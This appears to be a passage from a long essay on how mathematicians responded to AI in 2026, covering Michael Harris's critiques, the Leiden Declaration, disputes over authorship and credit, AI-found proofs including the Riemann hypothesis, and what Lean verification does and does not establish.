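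His account of the companies' motives is more doubtful. In an August discussion on Silicon Reckoner, a commenter called Tony, apparently the mathematician Tony Feng, wrote that the labs were trying to develop general abilities and did not treat mathematics as a marketing gimmick. Harris replied that what executives tell investors matters more than what mathematicians inside the labs experience. He cited Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had said on the business channel CNBC that $2,000 of computing had solved ten long-standing problems and invited viewers to imagine the same ability applied to biology.

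Brockman's interview shows that OpenAI uses mathematics to impress investors, but not that this is why it works on mathematics. Another commenter, who warned that the account was partly gossip, said OpenAI does this work because it brings publicity, because methods developed for mathematics turned out to improve coding too, and because mathematicians on the staff enjoy it. This account seems the most plausible, and it is enough for Harris's argument, because a company can have good scientific reasons for working on a problem and still time the announcement to suit its investors.

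Harris also calls mathematics a gift economy, in which a proof or definition counts as mathematics only if its authors share it freely, and there are no trade secrets. This criticism applies more to the companies' methods than to their results. OpenAI has published its proofs, many with Lean code, but outsiders know little about how the company trained the model that found them.

As an example of how the industry treats mathematicians, Harris cites an email his department received in late January 2026. In it, Handshake AI offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. Harris calls this alienated labour, Marx's term for work whose product belongs to someone else. The firm that commissioned the project would own the results, and the mathematicians would presumably never learn its name. He compares them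 with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, some of whom earn less than $2 an hour for small online tasks. The mathematicians would earn a hundred to two hundred times as much but would have no more control over what they produced.

By this definition, much ordinary employment is alienated. Harris's complaint is that mathematical research was one of the few exceptions, a job people do because they like it. Outsiders may not find this a good reason to protect it, and some mathematicians don't either. Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, is uneasy about rejecting an easier way of doing mathematics just because a tiny fraction of people enjoy the hard way. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians often confuse fears for their jobs, which he shares, with the aims of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand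 mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. This objection weakens Harris's argument from enjoyment more than his argument from understanding.

### Hidden labour and machine checking

Harris suspects that companies hide how much human work goes into results they call autonomous. In March 2026 Google DeepMind presented a theorem in algebraic geometry as entirely the work of its agent Aletheia. But 28 people signed the paper introducing Aletheia, about a quarter of them mathematicians. Commercial secrecy and non-disclosure agreements conceal how the system was trained, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its ability came from these people.

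Feng, who has trained such models, thinks Harris overestimates this. In a message that Harris printed in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Feng wrote that most academics who work with AI companies only give feedback on the models, and that he had not passed on any of his expertise in his own training work. He thinks that, to a first approximation, mathematical ability emerges from statistical pattern matching at huge scale. Harris presented this alongside an answer generated by Claude, according to which companies train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Neither account gives mathematicians a large role.

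Feng's testimony is useful, but outsiders can't check it because he revealed no trade secrets. First Proof's later rounds rule out hidden help while a system is working on a problem, but they don't show what went into its training.

The other dispute concerns formalization. Thomas Hales proved in 1998 that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible packing of equal spheres. His proof relied on more than 100,000 lines of code, and the referees gave up before fully verifying it. Hales then led an 11-year project to formalize the proof. But Harris thinks formalizing research is almost always a waste of time, and he considered forbidding anyone to formalize his future articles. He knew he could not enforce a ban, but he wanted to show that people can still make decisions about the future of mathematics.

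Harris told Hales about the idea at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, and Hales called it irresponsible. Hales said such an example could eventually allow industry to build bridges that collapse and planes that crash. He later explained that he had been thinking of software bugs. Harris accepts formalization for checking software, but expects formalized mathematics to serve mainly autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

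Hales's case for machine checking is strong for software but weak for Harris's papers, because an aircraft is unlikely to depend on them. The commenter Tony gave a better reason, which is that almost every mathematics paper of appreciable length contains serious mistakes. Harris replied that his own mistakes had not wrecked mathematics and that the right kind of mistake can lead to insight. That kind of insight may come from mistakes people make while thinking, but, as Tony answered, this is a poor defence of mistakes in published papers.

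The results of 2026 weaken only part of Harris's case. His doubts about autonomy depend partly on what AI can do, and they look weaker now. His warning about a flood of papers that nobody can check also looks weaker, because Gowers reports that he formalized a complicated paper with an AI system without knowing any Lean. Harris's points about ownership, secrecy, paid work and the purpose of mathematics do not depend on AI being weak. They arguably matter more if AI is strong, since a company whose model can do research has more influence over mathematics.

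### The Leiden Declaration

Harris has also tried to turn these criticisms into rules. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Harris (2026) recounts in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that 16 of them began drafting a statement of principles at the end of the week. Their involvement with AI ranged from total avoidance to collaboration with industry labs. Gizmodo quotes one of them, Rodrigo Ochigame, as saying that the process "tested everyone's patience".

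The group released the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. It lists five values of mathematical research and a threat to each. For example, mathematicians expect results to have authors who take credit and responsibility, but AI models often fail to cite the work they draw on. The declaration makes 23 recommendations for three audiences but does not call for a ban on AI.

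| Audience | Number | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mathematicians | 11 | Disclose the use of AI; find and credit earlier work; take responsibility for correctness; choose tools with care |
| Mathematical organizations and non-profit funders | 8 | Insist on peer review; oppose training on authors' work without consent; support laboratories independent of industry |
| Policymakers | 4 | Protect authors' rights; consult experts instead of relying on press releases; regulate the industry; fund public computing |

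One of the group's four recommendations to policymakers is headed "Don't believe the hype". The group also asked that joint projects with industry meet the same standards as other mathematical work and let company employees speak openly.

Harris somewhat overstates one provision. According to his essay, the group agreed completely that mathematicians should not help develop technology for warfare, oppression or mass surveillance. The published text only asks mathematicians to evaluate the consequences of their research and to withdraw from harmful work "if necessary".

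More than 130 people had signed the declaration by its release, over 2,100 by 11 June and over 3,300 by the end of July. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, as did Tao and Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist. A Nature editorial also endorsed it, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026). However, Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, and Tao called the declaration "an excellent starting point".

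At the end of July, Harris found no signatories who listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as their employer, and concluded that the industry was hostile. Employees may instead have been cautious about signing. Several people at Axiom, a mathematics startup, did sign.

Disclosure of AI use has become more common. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of mathematics preprints doing so rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. By late November it was about half, according to Quanta Magazine. The declaration may explain some of this increase, but the models also improved greatly over the same months, so there was more use to disclose.

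One commenter on Harris's newsletter, who signs as Grigori, objects that the declaration suggests using AI may be immoral and also calls on mathematicians to disclose it, without protecting those who do. Hiring committees might hold an honest disclosure against a candidate, which would reward people for keeping quiet, and the declaration doesn't adequately address this problem.

### Who is the author of an AI proof?

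The most contested recommendation is "Affirm the humanity of authorship", which reserves credit and responsibility for people. The issue had already come up in May, when an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that the technical paper named only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI explained that the whole company had achieved the result, not just the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which does not accept AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper.

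Gowers took part in the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration, and one of his main doubts is about authorship. He imagines a future AI that reads the literature, finds problems, solves them and formalizes the solutions, leaving humans nothing to take credit or responsibility for. He thinks that humans already can't take credit for the Erdős solution, although people explained it well and the model built on human mathematics. He suggests that if theorems stopped belonging to mathematicians, that might be no worse than stars not being named after astronomers. Hales gave Harris the same reason for not signing.

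But Gowers shares much of Harris's concern about understanding. If one person gets a solution from an AI with a single prompt and another works out how to explain it, Gowers would give most of the credit to the second. He mainly fears that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts, so that the literature keeps growing while the community able to read it disappears.

Harris replies that authorship is a social convention, so mathematicians have to settle the matter politically, as physicists have done for their large collaborations. One group at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, required its authors to put in 12 hours a week. Harris's own test is intention, so if falling blocks happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they would not be its author. The comparison is rather unfair to AI, since the blocks fall by chance while an AI system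 searches for a proof, though whether that search involves intention is disputed.

OpenAI released ten mathematical results around the start of August, with a statement that Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces. OpenAI expressed respect for the declaration's signatories but argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. The company took responsibility for the results' correctness. Harris saw OpenAI's position as directly contradicting the declaration, and one of his co-authors called it clever to take "all responsibility and no credit". Harris also noted that the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, requires every author to be an identifiable human being and does not allow collective authorship, which excludes both AI systems and companies.

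Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Much of this dispute comes from treating credit and responsibility as inseparable. Gowers and OpenAI are right that a person who did not find a proof should not claim to have found it. But Gowers goes too far in suggesting that formalization could leave nothing for anyone to be responsible for, because somebody still has to check the formal statement and the citations. One of Harris's readers proposed listing the AI as a co-author while a human takes responsibility for the whole paper. Another objected that credit should go to whoever will take the blame, and that blaming software has no effect on it. Naming a person who takes responsibility for the paper, and stating plainly that an AI found the proof,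 would address most of these concerns without calling the AI an author.

### Whether AI is an outside force

Harris also criticizes mathematicians who largely agree with him. Tao endorsed the declaration in his lecture at the Congress, and most speakers at a panel on AI the next day referred to it. Harris was frustrated that they discussed AI as a "massive exogenous force", like a natural phenomenon, rather than as something a small number of very rich people had decided to build.

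This is a fair criticism of the language, but for most mathematicians AI does come from outside. The declaration concedes that mathematicians have no role in corporate decisions comparable to their role in universities and public policy. They can decide what to publish, reward and teach, and whom to work with, but not whether OpenAI trains another model.

Tao does not think mathematicians have to accept the changes passively. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that he used the lecture to urge them to think ahead. He soon had a chance to do so himself. In August, students at Caltech announced a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems, with Anthropic and OpenAI each promising $1 million in computing credits. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it,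 partly because they feared that the companies would take credit for the students' work. Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, persuaded the two sides to talk. OpenAI withdrew, and Anthropic and the organizers agreed to part ways. A trading firm and a nonprofit led by Tao supported the event instead. The students changed the task to finding new proofs of old results and gave some teams two months to write them up with mentors.

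## The AI proofs of 2026: whether mathematicians count them as contributions

Tao and Harris presented much of their case before most of the evidence existed. Between May and December 2026, AI systems settled dozens of well-known open problems, so mathematicians could react to finished proofs instead of forecasts. The remaining disagreement is over whether a correct proof that few people have read, or can read, is already a contribution to mathematics.

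### What AI proved

In May, an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Three points can give three such pairs, by forming an equilateral triangle, and four points can give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed positive δ, and a proof is needed to show that this holds across the whole family.

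In September, OpenAI proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. The equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. A singularity forms when a smooth flow breaks down because the velocity somewhere grows without limit. "With forcing" means that f is not zero. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, accepts a proof of breakdown with forcing as a solution if the force is smooth and well behaved. Such a proof leaves open whether a flow can break down with no outside force.

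The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1 lie on the centre line, at 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's October release contained a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros in the strip with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. Leech and colleagues note that nobody had previously excluded more than a thin, narrowing part of the strip. The weaker result limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, these limits are roughly 10^21 and 10^12.

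Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof also covers a generalization used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. The Clay Institute still lists the problem as active, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

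*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The results do not support the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372.

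Mentions measure fame better than importance, and companies have a strong incentive to try famous problems first, so the 32% shouldn't be extended to open problems in general. But no plausible change to the ranking would remove the jump from at most four a year to 32 in six months.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had been doing research closely related to OpenAI's work on fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* gives both sides of the dispute over credit that followed.

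OpenAI acknowledges that it heard rumours that others had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Institute offers prizes. It says that on 1 September it set a new internal model to work on the rest. Sam Altman wrote that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too." The company used roughly 10,000 agents and put the cost in the millions of dollars.

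Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make their exchanges public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. These accounts of private conversations are unproven allegations.

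OpenAI said it did not access either man's user data while working on the proof. It said it "cannot rule out" that data from their use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Altman wrote that, now that OpenAI can see the other work, the two approaches appear to be different.

Altman is hardly a neutral judge of that, but outside specialists could compare the arguments, and a clear difference would weaken the suspicion of copying. It wouldn't entirely settle who deserves credit, because even a rumour that a famous problem has been solved makes spending millions on similar problems look more worthwhile. OpenAI's own account also gives researchers an awkward choice about whether to use its tools for unpublished work, since the company can compete with them using far more computing power. OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise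 customers' data by default, and users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out.

### The October release in numbers

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model. It withdrew three of them within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The table combines figures from that article, from Leech and colleagues, and from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about formalization.

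| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a reported result | 372 | 9% of problems tried |
| Counted by OpenAI as fully solved | about 234 | 6% of problems tried |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 2.5% of problems tried |
| Manuscripts | 722 | |
| Withdrawn on 7 October | 3 | 0.4% of manuscripts |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 | 2% of manuscripts |
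| Accompanied by some Lean code | about 325 | 45% of manuscripts |

A 9% success rate indicates high capability, because these were open problems and specialists had failed to solve some of them for decades. But the rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%, so neither figure is the model's probability of solving open problems in general.

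The withdrawals are a poor guide to reliability because they count only the errors found in one day, in papers that take specialists weeks or months to read. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction used by two others that depended on it. Other papers in the release also depend on each other. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for any given equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, but it relies on two other new results from the release. Leech and colleagues consider the 14 repairs normal for research at this level, which seems fair. The true number of errors is probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

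OpenAI reported its results less selectively than its critics sometimes suggest. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that the company disclosed the number of attempts, so readers can calculate the overall failure rate, though they cannot tell whether the failures cluster in particular fields. The mathematician Henry Wilton was therefore only half right when he complained that OpenAI had not shared its failure rates or how it selected problems.

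The headline theorem, the quasi-Riemann result, is also unrepresentative. OpenAI said that it did not come from the company's standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing than the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Quoting the theorem alongside that average would badly mislead readers, even though both facts are correct.

### What "checked in Lean" covers

Xena's post lists questions to ask before accepting that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. The post's example is two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

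In the October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had described the files only as code accompanying the papers and never claimed more, so the hype would come from anyone who called every such paper "verified". In November many of the other checks had still not been done, although Xena saw no reason to expect them to fail.

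Alpöge's proof received all of them within about a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified four things:

- the library's statement of the hypothesis is correct, and experts had vetted it carefully;
- the code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools;
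- several separately written checkers accept the proof.

The last point matters because a bug in Lean's own logic was found in August 2026. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the tests. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

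Lean checked less of a later result. On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely many. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the claim of infinitely many needs its own check.

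### Whether a correct proof is enough

Many specialists readily called the October results contributions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, who found one of his favourite methods in the solutions to two problems. The method replaces a manifold, a smooth space of any dimension, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. He called the AI solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned that the same trick had solved two such different problems.

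Sauer's testimony is good evidence that some of the proofs contain ideas mathematicians can recognize and reuse. It also shows how much the model relied on human work, although in this case the person whose work it used could see that it had done so.

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with Lean code. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard method (assuming P ≠ NP). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She described the paper as "impossible to read" without AI help, with citations that were often irrelevant and a bizarre new construction unlike those her field had tried. She also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

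Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, welcomes the results, including the solution of a problem he posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most people expected. Aaronson wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to account for their conduct in mathematics and, more importantly, for the risks AI poses to civilization. But he rejects the view that companies should leave open problems alone. He argues that anyone may try to solve a problem and that a ban would protect mathematicians' careers without any demonstrated benefit to the public. It would also be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers have the same tools.

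Aaronson's argument works against a ban, but it doesn't cover how a company should release what it finds. The better part of the Association for Human Mathematics' case concerns that question. The group condemned the release the next day. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, denies that it advances the subject and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. People mocked one sentence in particular: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." That sentence is absurd as a rule about who may solve problems, but it is more reasonable as a complaint about labour, because OpenAI left hundreds of papers for unpaid specialists to check and explain. Wilton expected to need months just to go through the dozen or so that he cares about.

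The group also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers. It says the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, had advised companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson writes that OpenAI released the results on the advisers' recommendation. Both accounts could be true if the advisers opposed the testing but preferred publication once the results existed.

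Denying that the release advances mathematics goes too far, even if advancing mathematics means improving human understanding. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had already unpacked that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Experts had therefore read the proof of this weaker theorem within two weeks, while the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came out in November as code, with no paper to explain it.

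De Toffoli and Duede would not call the November result a proof. They define a proof as something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. The result does not yet meet this definition, but that makes the disagreement mostly about the word "proof". Number theorists have written many papers that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop the assumption whether or not anyone understands why it holds. They still lack the explanation, which comes after verification in Tao's five-stage account.

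Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026) that AI is capable of "groundbreaking contributions", but he calls the October papers "atrociously written" and says their attribution falls short of the profession's standards. Because mathematicians have little control over trillion-dollar companies, he wants them to change hiring, publishing and training, which they do control. He also hopes that AI will free people from spending careers on the first natural conjecture they can't prove, and let them pursue broader questions.

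Calegari compares the release to the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Daniel Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983, though one case took two more decades. The success reduced interest in the subject, even though rich questions remained. He concludes that mathematicians should reward people who rework such results and find the questions still worth asking, as Gorenstein and others did with a revised proof.

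The example also supports the side Calegari is trying to console. Humans solved the problem over many years, and its solution drained the field, which is what the Fields medallists warned of in September. Calegari says the release made barely any progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, his own field. But Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who works on probability, wrote that it claimed to settle every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Hiring reforms will help less if whole fields lose their main questions in a day, at least until people find new ones.

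### AI in ordinary papers

Mathematicians mostly use AI for work unrelated to famous problems. In Abrishami's count for Epoch AI, a quarter of August's mathematics preprints acknowledged AI, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. The November figure of about half doesn't separate substantial contributions from minor ones.

These numbers are good evidence that AI has become a normal tool, since authors are putting their own names to the work, but they are weak evidence of its value. An acknowledgement may refer to a key lemma or to corrected English, and authors decide what to report and what counts as substantial. AI could also raise the share by helping people write papers that nobody needs. Later work that builds on a result would be better evidence, and Leech and colleagues found a follow-up to the quasi-Riemann proof within days of its release.
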